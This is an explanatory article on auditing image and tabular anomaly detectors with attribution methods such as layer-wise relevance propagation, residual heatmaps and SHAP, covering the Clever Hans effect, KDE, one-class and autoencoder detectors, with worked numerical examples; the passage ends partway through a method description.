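# Using explanation methods to audit whether an anomaly detector is right for the right reasons

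## How an anomaly detector can be right for the wrong reason

Anomaly detection finds observations that do not fit an established pattern of normal behaviour. Banks use it to catch fraudulent payments, hospitals to find signs of disease in scans, and factories to pull defective parts off a production line. Usually, a program learns from examples that are all or nearly all normal. It then gives each new input an anomaly score, which rises as the input looks less like the training data. Someone sets a threshold, and any input that scores above it raises an alarm.

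Unlike a classifier that separates cats from dogs, an anomaly detector cannot train on labelled examples that fairly represent both of its classes, normal and anomalous. Anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, so a handful of labelled anomalies rarely represents the rest. They define an input $x$ as anomalous if the probability density of normal data, $p^+(x)$, is at or below some small threshold. A detector therefore has to estimate where the normal data lie, and it treats everything outside that region as suspect, whatever the cause.

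This makes detectors hard to evaluate. Researchers can get test anomalies by relabelling some classes of an ordinary image collection as anomalous, corrupting normal images artificially, or collecting real anomalies and having an expert label them. Ruff and colleagues consider the last option ideal, but they still expect real anomalies to vary more widely and more finely than the collected ones. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) write in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* that a test built on a few labelled outliers can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate a detector.

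### Three ways to compute an anomaly score

Three families of detector appear often in research on explaining anomaly scores. Each measures distance from something different.

A distance-based detector compares the input with stored normal examples. Kernel density estimation (KDE), a classical statistical method, behaves this way. Up to constants, its score is

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2\right)$$

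Here $x$ is the input written as a list of numbers (for an image, its pixel values), $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the stored examples, and $\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the features of $x$ and $x_j$. The expression is a soft minimum of these squared distances, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the nearest examples dominate. For example, if three stored examples are at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, the score with $\gamma = 1$ is 0.95, close to the smallest squared distance. With $\gamma = 0.01$, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every input, the score is 4.6, close to the plain average of 4.7.

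PatchCore, a more recent detector in this family, works on patches of an image instead of single pixels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes how it scores an image. A network already trained on other images turns each patch into a list of features, and the detector measures the distance from each patch to its nearest match in a memory of normal patches. The largest of these distances becomes the score, so one odd patch is enough to give the whole image a high score.

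A reconstruction-based detector has no stored examples to consult. It is usually an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder that builds a copy, $r(x)$, from the code. The score is the squared error of the copy:

$$o(x) = \lVert x - r(x)\rVert^2$$

The network must compress its input, because an unrestricted network could copy every input exactly and score everything at zero. After training on normal data, the network should copy normal inputs well and anomalies badly. The residual is the feature-by-feature difference $x - r(x)$ between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $r(x)$.

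A one-class detector learns a region that encloses the normal data. Older versions draw the boundary around the data themselves or around a fixed mathematical transformation of them. The deep version uses a neural network $\phi$ to turn the input into a list of features and measures the distance to a centre $c$:

$$o(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c\rVert^2$$

Training pulls the normal examples towards $c$. Without other constraints, a network could achieve this by mapping every input to $c$, including anomalies. To prevent this, designers restrict the architecture, add a penalty, or use a pretrained network and keep its features frozen.

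### What the usual measurements record

Much of the evidence on image detectors comes from one dataset, MVTec AD, which the machine-vision company MVTec built for industrial inspection. It holds over 5,000 high-resolution photographs in 15 categories. Ten are objects, such as bottles, screws and zippers, and five are textures, such as wood and carpet. The training photographs show only defect-free products, while the test photographs also include defective ones. Each photograph of a defective product comes with a defect mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the defect.

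*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still treats MVTec AD as the standard benchmark and each of its categories as a separate dataset. Some categories are small. The toothbrush category, for example, has 60 training photographs and 30 defective test photographs. Detectors nonetheless score close to the maximum, and *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) cites one with an AUC of 99.8%.

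AUC, the commonest measure in the field, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose eventual use nobody has settled. (Ruff and colleagues caution that it can flatter a detector when anomalies make up a tiny share of the test set.)

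Other measures apply once the detector has a threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies. Recall is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm, and the false negative rate is the share that don't. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a batch contains 50 defective parts and the detector raises 50 alarms, 40 of them correct, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8 and the false negative rate is 20%. F1 doesn't account for how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so a factory that would much rather recheck a good part than ship a bad one should watch the false negative rate.

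### Clever Hans

In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintentional changes in his handler's posture and expression (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). Machine-learning researchers now use the term "Clever Hans effect" for cases where a model makes correct predictions based on the wrong features.

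The best-known case in image recognition comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image content. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy.

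To find out how, the researchers used attribution. An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output; Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, call the same thing a feature relevance explanation. For an image, one can draw the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the model, layer by layer, so that the contributions $R_p$ of the individual pixels add up to the output $f(x)$:

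$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a line of text crediting the picture's origin, and nobody had noticed that these tags were concentrated in the horse photographs.

A heatmap alone might have been misleading, so the researchers edited the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's horse prediction but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector prediction from car to horse. Clustering the neural network's heatmaps later showed that it also used an irrelevant cue, recognising aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the picture.

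### Why AUC cannot catch it

The same thing can happen to an anomaly detector, and an invented example shows why the test score doesn't reveal it. A factory that makes metal lids tests two detectors on six photographs, three of sound lids and three of scratched ones. The technician tilted the scratched lids to make the scratches easier to see, which left a bright glare in one corner of those photographs. Detector A responds to the scratches, while detector B responds to the glare.

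| Photograph | Scratch | Glare | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, sound 1 | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| Test, sound 2 | no | no | 2 | 1 |
| Test, sound 3 | no | no | 2 | 3 |
| Test, scratched 1 | yes | yes | 7 | 8 |
| Test, scratched 2 | yes | yes | 8 | 6 |
| Test, scratched 3 | yes | yes | 9 | 9 |
| In use, scratched | yes | no | 8 | 2 |
| In use, sound | no | yes | 2 | 8 |

The test photographs form nine pairs of one scratched and one sound lid. Both detectors score the scratched lid higher in all nine pairs, so both have an AUC of 1. A threshold of 5 gives both an F1 score of 1 and a false negative rate of zero. On the production line, where nobody tilts the lids, B misses the scratched lid and flags a sound one that happens to catch the light.

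AUC depends only on the labels and the order of the scores, so it does not measure which pixels produced a score. Six thousand more photographs by the same technician would not help, because the glare would accompany the scratch in those too. Pathak and colleagues make the general point that test data drawn in the same way as the training data keep the same biases and so hide the shortcut. A test set with deliberately changed conditions is more likely to expose the shortcut. For example, MVTec AD 2, the successor to MVTec AD, includes test images under lighting that may not appear in the training images. But such a test can only expose reliance on conditions that its designers thought to change.

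Detector B has made no statistical mistake. If no training photograph contained glare, then glare is unusual, and an unusual picture should get a high score. The features are wrong only relative to what the factory wants to find. An auditor therefore needs something that specifies that target, such as a defect mask or an inspector's judgement, before calling a heatmap good or bad.

### Faults from the data and faults from the model

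The horse classifier's fault came mainly from a misleading correlation in its training data. The correlation was not the only cause, because a neural network trained on the same photographs mostly ignored the tag, though that network had also been trained on other images beforehand. An anomaly detector trained only on normal examples cannot learn to associate a tag with defects, since its training data contains no defects. The data can still mislead in two ways. The normal examples may be too uniform, so that the detector later flags a harmless change of lamp or camera as an anomaly. Or the test set may contain a coincidence like the glare, which raises the detector's score for a response it already had.

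The other source is the detector's own structure. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) trained a KDE model, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model on the same images and found that the worst-affected categories differed between models. The data alone can't easily explain this difference. They proposed that each model has a built-in weakness that more data would not remove, and gave a reason for each weakness.

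For KDE the reason is mathematical. In spaces with very many dimensions, the distances between randomly drawn points become more and more alike, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Write $\bar d$ for the average squared distance from the input to the stored examples. When all the individual distances lie close to $\bar d$, on the scale that $\gamma$ sets, each exponential in the KDE formula is nearly a straight line. The deviations from $\bar d$ then cancel in the sum, and what remains is

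$$o(x) \approx \lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the normal examples. This is the averaging behaviour of the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.01$. The detector has stopped looking for a close match and measures the difference from an average picture. Every plank of wood differs from the average plank in its grain, all over the image, and a small stain adds little to that total. More photographs of sound planks would only pin down the average more precisely.

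An autoencoder goes wrong when its reconstruction of an anomalous input does not resemble normal data either. The reconstruction is then a poor reference, so the errors can be large in harmless places and small at the real defect. Deep one-class models compress the input and discard many of its variations. This helps a classifier ignore irrelevant detail, but an anomaly may consist of the very variation that the network discards.

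Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) reach the same diagnosis with different detectors. Networks trained on labels tend to learn to filter out fine-grained noise, and they argue that common anomaly detectors lack such a filter. One of their detectors relied on this noise so heavily that a better method of shrinking the photographs made it miss more defects.

It is less certain how cleanly the two sources separate in practice. When Ruff and colleagues tested nine detectors on the wood category of MVTec AD, KDE had the highest AUC, but in the example they show, its heatmap highlighted the grain rather than the liquid stain that was the defect. They attribute this to a chance correlation in the test set between the grain's stripes and the anomalies. The 2020 paper attributes it to the averaging. These explanations are compatible because the averaging explains why KDE responds to grain at all, and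 the correlation explains why that response earns a high score. They call for different remedies, though. New test images can break the correlation and lower the inflated AUC, but the detector will keep responding to grain until somebody changes how it measures distance.

Ruff and colleagues recommend explaining a detector's scores, improving the detector, and then explaining it again until its strategy is satisfactory. With a check on the explanation itself, an audit has four steps:

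1. Attribute the anomaly score to the features of the input.
2. Judge whether the highlighted features are the ones that should matter, using defect masks where they exist.
3. Test the explanation, for instance by changing the highlighted features and seeing whether the score responds.
4. Repair the detector and repeat the first three steps.

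## Tracing a distance-based or one-class score back to the input

When a detector measures distance, a person can divide a small anomaly score among the input's features by hand. The rules for doing this come from research on the one-class support vector machine (SVM), a detector that keeps some of its normal training examples and compares each new input with them. The same rules work for kernel density estimation (KDE) and, with additions, for deep one-class networks.

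### Why an outlier calls for a minimum

Training a one-class SVM selects some of the normal examples, known as support vectors, and gives each one a positive weight. Write $u_1,\dots,u_m$ for the support vectors and $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ for their weights, which add up to 1. In the commonest version the trained model computes

$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

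where $\sigma$ sets how far the influence of each support vector reaches. Every term measures similarity, so $g(x)$ is large for a typical input and close to zero for an unusual one.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, argue that this sum is suited to explaining normal inputs but not anomalous ones. They imagine a detector trained on pictures of aeroplanes, with each support vector acting as a template. A picture is normal if any template matches it, which can be expressed well by a maximum over the similarities, or by a sum as its soft version. A picture is an outlier only if all the templates fail to match. Expressing this with a maximum would require a template for every possible picture without an aeroplane, and there are exponentially many of those. A minimum over distances is much simpler, because if even the smallest distance is large, no template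 matches.

The score $g$ also flattens out far from the data. With a single support vector, $g$ is about 0.000004 at a distance of $5\sigma$ and practically zero at $10\sigma$, so the two inputs look equally anomalous. In contrast, $-\log g$ is 12.5 at the nearer point and 50 at the farther one. The 2018 paper requires this growth in a measure of outlierness, which must never be negative and must keep increasing like some power of the distance far from the data.

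### Rewriting the trained model as a network

LRP needs layers to pass a score through, and a one-class SVM has none. Taking the logarithm supplies them. The score $o(x) = -\log g(x)$ splits into two steps:

$$h_j = \frac{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log \alpha_j, \qquad o(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(-h_j)$$

The first step measures a distance to each support vector and adds a penalty for support vectors with a small weight. The second step takes a soft minimum of the results. Together, the two steps compute exactly $-\log g(x)$, so the model is the same and needs no retraining. The explanation needs no training data beyond the support vectors the model already stores. The journal version, *Towards explaining anomalies* (2020), calls this rewriting "neuralization".

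Several similarity functions allow this, including the Gaussian above. For the t-Student function, which decreases more slowly with distance, the score is $m/g(x)$ and the soft minimum becomes a harmonic mean. KDE gives every stored example the same weight, and its score from the previous section already has the right form, with $\gamma$ in place of $1/(2\sigma^2)$.

Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) described other detectors using a common scheme with three stages: feature extraction, distance computation and pooling. KDE has only the last two stages. A deep one-class model has only the first two, because it computes a single distance and so has nothing to pool. An autoencoder has only the distance stage, but it measures distance from a reconstruction that changes with the input, and this dependence needs separate treatment.

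### Sharing out the score

The backward pass reverses the two steps. Write $d_j = \lVert x-x_j\rVert^2$ for the squared distance from the input to the normal example $x_j$. The pooling rule gives each normal example a share of the score according to its weight in the soft minimum, or softmin weight:

$$R_j = w_j\, o(x), \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(-\gamma d_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-\gamma d_k)}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the shares add up to the score. If every distance falls by the same amount, the soft minimum falls by that amount too, and the weights don't change. Lowering all the distances by $o(x)$ therefore brings the score down to zero along a straight line, and the $j$-th distance contributes exactly its share, $w_j\,o(x)$, to that drop.

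For a normal input one could stop here and report which stored examples it resembles. That tells an auditor little about an outlier. Seen from far away, two support vectors look much alike, and the useful information lies in the direction and distance between the outlier and the data. The distance rule therefore divides each example's share among the features in proportion to the squared differences:

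$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - x_{ij})^2}{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}\; R_j$$

where $x_i$ is feature $i$ of the input and $x_{ij}$ is the same feature of example $j$. This rule is an application of integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of a function along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Here each normal example serves as the reference for its own share.

Take an input $x=(3,1,0)$, two normal examples at $(0,0,0)$ and $(3,4,0)$, and $\gamma=1$. The score is $-\log(e^{-10}+e^{-9}) = 8.69$.

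| | Example (0,0,0) | Example (3,4,0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from $x$ | 10 | 9 | |
| Softmin weight | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Share of the score | 2.34 | 6.35 | 8.69 |
| of which feature 1 | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 |
| of which feature 2 | 0.23 | 6.35 | 6.58 |
| of which feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the relevance goes to the second feature. The nearer example has the same value as $x$ on the first feature, so all of its share of the relevance goes to the second. The first feature gets 2.10 only because the other example, which is slightly farther away, has some influence.

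A sharper minimum removes that influence. With $\gamma=10$ the weights are 0.00005 and 0.99995, the score is 9.00, and almost all of it goes to the second feature. With $\gamma=0.1$ the weights are nearly equal, and the first feature's share rises from 24% to 43%. All three cases use the same input and normal examples, so the attributions differ because of the detector. If a KDE heatmap highlights the grain of a plank and barely marks the stain, the explanation may well be accurate and the detector at fault.

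Comparing the input only with its nearest normal example is simpler but unstable, because a tiny change in the input can switch which example is nearest. In the same setting, an input at $(3,\,0.87,\,0)$ is closest to $(0,0,0)$, and this method assigns 9 to the first feature and 0.76 to the second. An input at $(3,\,0.88,\,0)$ is closest to $(3,4,0)$, and the method assigns 0 to the first feature and 9.73 to the second. Two such different heatmaps for nearly identical parts would confuse an inspector. The softmin weights change gradually and avoid this jump, at least while $\gamma$ is moderate.

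The rules are approximate. The distance rule treats the softmin weights as fixed, although they also depend on the input, so it is most accurate when one example dominates. With a one-class SVM, part of the score may also not be assigned to any feature. If both examples above are support vectors with a weight of one half, the score rises to 9.38, but the method assigns only 9.10 of it to the features. The other 0.28 comes from the weight penalty, which the method leaves out because no difference between $x$ and a support vector accounts for it.

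### Why a plain gradient fails

An obvious alternative is sensitivity analysis, which measures how sensitive the score is to each feature by squaring the slope of the score with respect to that feature. It requires no rewriting, and standard software does it automatically for any differentiable model.

For distance-based detectors it can fail completely. Consider the point halfway between the two normal examples, $(1.5,\,2,\,0)$. Its squared distance to each is 6.25 and its score is 5.56, so it is clearly unlike either. The gradient of the score is

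$$\nabla o(x) = \sum_j w_j \cdot 2\,(x - x_j) = (1.5,\,2,\,0) + (-1.5,\,-2,\,0) = 0$$

Moving the input away from one example brings it closer to the other. The two effects cancel, so sensitivity analysis gives every feature zero relevance. The backward rules give the first feature a relevance of 2.00 and the second 3.56, which again add up to the score.

This can easily happen with real data. If a factory makes red and blue capsules, a purple capsule lies between two clusters of normal examples. The detector flags it only because of its colour, but the gradient can miss the colour because it measures how the score would change if the input changed slightly, not what makes up the score. Kauffmann and colleagues (2018) add that the slope of an unsquared distance is the same whether the input is near or far, so the heatmap doesn't reflect how anomalous the input is.

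### How the rules performed in tests

The 2018 paper compared the method with simpler ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The researchers cut 50,000 photographs into more than 31 million patches of 7 by 7 pixels and trained a one-class SVM on 30,000 random patches. A photograph's score was the sum of its patch scores. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them and recorded how fast the score fell. A good ranking puts the pixels that matter first, so the score should drop early.

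Removing a pixel by painting it grey may create a new anomaly and raise the score, so the researchers instead set the pixel's difference from every support vector to zero at once. A real picture usually couldn't match all the support vectors in this way, but the procedure guarantees that the score ends at a normal level.

In the main comparison, the backward rules beat sensitivity analysis, the squared difference from the nearest support vector, the squared difference from the average pixel value, a standard edge detector and a random order. They were also the most reliable across six similarity functions. The paper presents the results as curves without summary scores, so the size of the lead is hard to state. For exponential functions, which include the Gaussian, the nearest-support-vector method came close to the same performance. That fits the worked example, where a sharp minimum leaves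 only one example with any influence.

The test somewhat favours the method, because it removes squared differences between the input and the support vectors, and the method ranks pixels by those same differences. A good result therefore shows that the ranking follows the detector's arithmetic, which is what an audit needs from this step, but it isn't evidence that the detector responds to the right things.

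Another experiment came closer to having a known correct answer. Normal inputs had a handwritten digit of one class on the left and a blank panel on the right. When the right panel contained a stray digit, the relevance fell mostly there. When the left digit also came from another class, relevance appeared on both sides. A simple statistical model that treats each pixel separately largely missed the wrong digit on the left. It divides each pixel's deviation by how much that pixel varied in training, so a mark on a panel that was always blank outweighs everything else.

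Readers can easily infer too much from a correct heatmap, as an example with text shows. Researchers trained a one-class SVM on neutral online comments, recording only which words each comment contained, and then gave it personal attacks. In one insult, the most relevant word was "fantastic", used sarcastically. The model could not recognize sarcasm; the word was relevant because it is rare in neutral comments. The model also assigned relevance to absent words, such as "the" and "of", because a typical comment contains them and a distance counts missing features just as it counts extra ones. Similarly, a heatmap of an image can highlight empty background where a normal product would have a part.

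### Passing the score through a deep network

A deep one-class detector computes the score $o(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2$. The distance rule still applies, but it divides the score among the network's internal features. People can't interpret those features, so we have to propagate the relevance back through the network to the pixels.

Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) first centre the features so that $c$ is zero. The score is then a sum of squares, and feature $k$, with value $a_k$, receives $R_k = a_k^2$. Each neuron in the layers below computes its value from a sum of inputs $a_j w_{jk}$, where $a_j$ is the value of neuron $j$ in the previous layer and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the connection. The backward rule shares a neuron's relevance among its inputs:

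$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\lambda\, w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\lambda\, w_{j'k}^{+})}\;R_k$$

Here $w_{jk}^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a setting the auditor chooses. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above and passes the total down by the same rule until the relevance reaches the pixels. $\lambda$ is zero for the last feature layer, which is linear and puts the features on a comparable scale.

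The choice of $\lambda$ changes how relevance is divided among the inputs. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 9 and two positive inputs, one contributing $+4$ to its value and the other $-1$. With $\lambda=0$ they receive 12 and $-3$. With $\lambda=1$ they receive 10.3 and $-1.3$, and with a very large $\lambda$ they receive 9 and 0. The total is 9 each time, so an auditor cannot tell which version is better by adding up the heatmap. The 2020 paper recommends favouring positive contributions because in practice the explanations then work better for strongly nonlinear networks. If an auditor changes $\lambda$ between two detectors, or between two audits of one detector, the heatmaps are no longer directly comparable.

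The choice of centre matters too, since all the relevance is relative to $c$. A feature with the value 2 receives 4 if its centre is 0 and only 0.25 if its centre is 1.5. Designers of Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), the standard deep one-class method, often set the centre by a rule of thumb. They run the normal data through the network before training it and take the average of the features. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, argue that this gives an imprecise boundary, and they make the centre part of the network's last layer so that training can adjust it. With the centre scaled to length 1 and $r$ as the radius of the boundary,

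$$\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - r^2 = w^{\top}\phi(x) + b + \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2, \qquad w=-2c,\quad b = 1-r^2$$

An auditor can read the centre and the radius directly from the weights, but the method needs a few labelled anomalies. The auditor also can't tell from the centre alone which pixels moved the input away from it.

Some evidence counts against applying these rules too widely. Tritscher and colleagues used the 2020 paper's LRP settings on photographs of wire mesh from MVTec AD and compared the heatmaps with the defect masks. They used a measure like AUC, computed over pixels instead of images, on which random noise scored 50. LRP scored 65.0, while multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value scored 76.5. The gap was wider on simulated financial fraud, at 65.3 against 88.1. However, one detector was an autoencoder and the other compared the features of two networks, so neither was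 a distance-based or one-class model. The results are a reason to test the rules again for each new architecture, but they don't show how well the rules work on one-class networks.

### Detectors that produce a map themselves

Some designs avoid the backward pass. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) describes Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), a detector whose output is already a coarse heatmap.

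An ordinary deep one-class network ends by mixing information from the whole picture into one list of features. FCDD leaves out those mixing layers. It uses only convolutional and pooling layers, which slide a small window across the layer before. Its output $\phi(X)$ for a picture $X$ is therefore a grid of numbers, each of which depends on a single region of the picture, its receptive field. The number in the lower left of the grid depends on the lower left of the picture. A further formula turns the grid into anomaly values, entry by entry:

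$$A(X) = \sqrt{\phi(X)^2+1}-1$$

Every entry in the grid is zero or more. Outputs of 0, 1 and 10 give entries of 0, 0.41 and 9.05, so large outputs count roughly in proportion to their size rather than to their square. The anomaly score is the sum of the entries, so the grid divides the score exactly among regions.

FCDD needs both normal and anomalous pictures during training. The penalty for a normal picture is the average entry of its grid, $\bar A$, so training pushes the entries towards zero. The penalty for an anomalous picture is $-\log(1-e^{-\bar A})$, which falls from 2.35 when $\bar A$ is 0.1 to 0.05 when $\bar A$ is 3, so training pushes the entries up. The anomalous pictures can be random photographs from an unrelated collection. For MVTec AD, where real defects are small, they were photographs of sound products with coloured blobs pasted on. The blobs introduce an assumption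 about what defects look like that a purely one-class detector doesn't make.

Restricting the architecture slightly reduces accuracy. A detector with a similar training objective but unrestricted layers reached an AUC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on a selection of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for FCDD.

The size of the receptive field affects the heatmap more than the detection. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the field from 18 pixels across to 32, the full width of the picture, lowered the detection AUC only from 0.933 to 0.924. On MVTec AD, the pixel-level AUC, which measures how well the heatmaps separate defective pixels from sound ones, fell from 0.88 with a field of 53 pixels to 0.75 with a field of 243, which covers the whole picture. With a field that large, every entry in the grid can respond to every pixel, so an entry's position no longer shows where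 the defect is. A very small field can't detect a defect that shows only across a whole object, such as two swapped parts.

The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so FCDD enlarges it. It replaces each entry with a blurred spot centred on that entry's receptive field and adds the spots together. The blur follows a Gaussian curve because earlier research found that the influence of pixels in a receptive field fades from the centre in roughly that way. Its width, $\sigma$, has no effect on the anomaly score, yet on MVTec AD widening it from 4 to 14 raised the pixel AUC from 0.857 to 0.922. So the fine detail in an FCDD heatmap is partly a matter of drawing. The grid establishes that *something* in a region raised the score, while the blur supplies a reasonable guess about where in the region it was. (The colours need care as well. Liznerski and colleagues chose the contrast separately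 for each figure, and a lower cut-off paints more of the picture red.)

These maps are still useful for audits. FCDD's heatmaps showed that a detector relied on watermarks, and engineers can train FCDD directly on defect masks.

PatchCore also produces a map, by a different route. It scores a picture by its worst-matching patch. Write $f_p(x)$ for the features that its network gives patch $p$, and $m_j$ for those of the normal patches in its memory:

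$$s_p(x) = \min_j \lVert f_p(x)-m_j\rVert, \qquad o(x)=\max_p s_p(x)$$

This combines the two kinds of pooling. It takes the minimum over stored patches because a patch is anomalous if none of them matches it, then the maximum over the picture's patches because a single anomalous patch makes the picture anomalous. The heatmap shows each patch distance $s_p$ at the patch's original position.

That heatmap contains information the score doesn't use. If four patches have distances of 2, 3, 8 and 9, the score is 9 and comes entirely from the last patch. The patch at 8 may be a second defect, or a harmless reflection that would set off an alarm in another image. An auditor should look at both patches, even though repairing the one at 8 wouldn't change this image's score. The heatmap also doesn't show which pixels made a patch's features unusual. Finding them requires propagating the distance back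 through the network, with rules like those for deep one-class models. If the network's receptive field is wider than the patch, the cause may lie outside the patch.

### What each method costs

The backward rules take little compute. For the three detectors in the 2020 paper, an explanation takes one pass through the model. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the rewriting to ordinary SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which choose between two known classes. Each explanation takes about as much compute as two predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier's output jumps from one class to the other, so there is no gradient to compute, but the rewritten network has the same decision boundary and has layers to propagate through.

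To trace a score back to the input, the auditor needs the stored examples or network weights, and somebody must work out a suitable rule for every type of layer. FCDD spares the auditor that work, but the manufacturer has to choose it before training, so it can't explain a detector that is already running.

Model-agnostic methods need only the ability to submit inputs and read the scores. LIME replaces random groups of features, records the scores, and fits a weighted sum to the results near the original input. SHAP estimates how much each feature changes the score on average when it is added to different combinations of the others. Both must replace the features they remove, and in anomaly detection the replacement can itself be anomalous. Tritscher and colleagues show an example in which a bent wire in a mesh is covered with the average colour of the training photographs. This hides the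 bent wire but leaves a smooth patch where there should be mesh.

They are also slow. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) measured how long they take on WAND, a detector for tabular data. WAND measures how far a point lies from the median along many random directions. The directions in which the point stands out also serve as its explanation, with no extra computation. Diop tested these explanations on 33 datasets by replacing the top-ranked features with their medians, then restoring them, and recording how quickly the score fell and recovered. A perfect result would be 1, and a random ranking scored about 0.

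| Explanation of WAND's score | Extra queries to the detector | Time per explanation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in directions | 0 | 0.04 ms | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 9,745 | 230 ms | 0.52 |
| LIME | 600 | 19 ms | 0.34 |

The faithfulness comparison is biased towards WAND, because WAND's explanation measures deviation from the same medians that the test substitutes. The comparison of how much computation the methods need doesn't have this problem. Built-in explanations are also not always good. Isolation Forest, a popular detector made of random decision trees, scored 0.03 when Diop derived an explanation from its own splits. ECOD, which scores each feature separately, provides explanations instantly but missed anomalies that consisted of an unusual combination of ordinary values. Its AUC on those was 0.53, compared with 0.91 for WAND.

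A model-agnostic method is the only option when a supplier provides a detector as a sealed service, or when nobody has rules for the detector's structure and it has no usable gradient. Other methods need only the detector's list of alarms. One of these, Contextual Outlier Interpretation (COIN), which Tritscher and colleagues review, takes the normal examples nearest to a flagged input and finds the features that best separate the input from them. This can help an investigator see what is odd about a payment, but it is no use for an audit, because two detectors that flag the same payment for entirely different reasons would get the same explanation.

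When an auditor can query a detector but not see inside it, the number of queries soon becomes the main constraint. If each query takes 10 milliseconds, which is plausible for an image network, 9,745 queries for one photograph take 97 seconds. That is practical for a few dozen alarms. For a whole test set, the auditor realistically has to group pixels into larger regions and accept a coarser heatmap, or get access to the model.

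## Explaining a detector that scores by reconstruction error

An autoencoder's anomaly score is already a sum over features, so engineers who want a heatmap usually just plot the terms of the sum:

$$R_i = \bigl(x_i - r_i(x)\bigr)^2, \qquad \sum_i R_i = o(x)$$

where $r_i(x)$ is feature $i$ of the reconstruction. This residual heatmap takes no extra computation and adds up exactly to the score. But it treats the reconstruction as fixed, although the reconstruction depends on the input too. A fault in one feature changes the code, and the code determines the reconstruction of every feature.

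### Blame for healthy features

A tank has three thermometers that normally give the same reading. An autoencoder whose code is a single number can store the average reading and copy it three times, which reproduces every normal input exactly. Then thermometer 1 jams and the readings are $(3,0,0)$. The average is 1, the reconstruction is $(1,1,1)$, and the squared residuals are 4, 1 and 1. The score is their sum, 6, and a third of it comes from the two thermometers that still work.

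Better training wouldn't fix this, because $(1,1,1)$ is the closest normal input to $(3,0,0)$. The misplaced share shrinks when more features carry the same information. With $n$ thermometers, one of them faulty, it is $1/n$. With only two, it is a half. The input $(3,0)$ is reconstructed as $(1.5,\,1.5)$, both squared residuals are 2.25, and the heatmap doesn't show which thermometer is faulty. No other method could either, since nothing in the data shows whether thermometer 1 reads too high or thermometer 2 too low. With three thermometers, two agree, so an auditor who assumes that faults are rare will suspect the other one.

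### Asking why the reconstruction differs

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, keep the residuals but add a reason for each of the large ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Rank the features by residual and keep the worst, enough of them to cover a chosen share of the total error (80% in the version they showed to users).
2. For each feature kept, use SHAP to estimate how much every other feature raised or lowered its reconstructed value.
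3. Separate the features that pushed the reconstruction away from the true value, which contribute to the anomaly, from those that pushed it towards the true value, which offset it.

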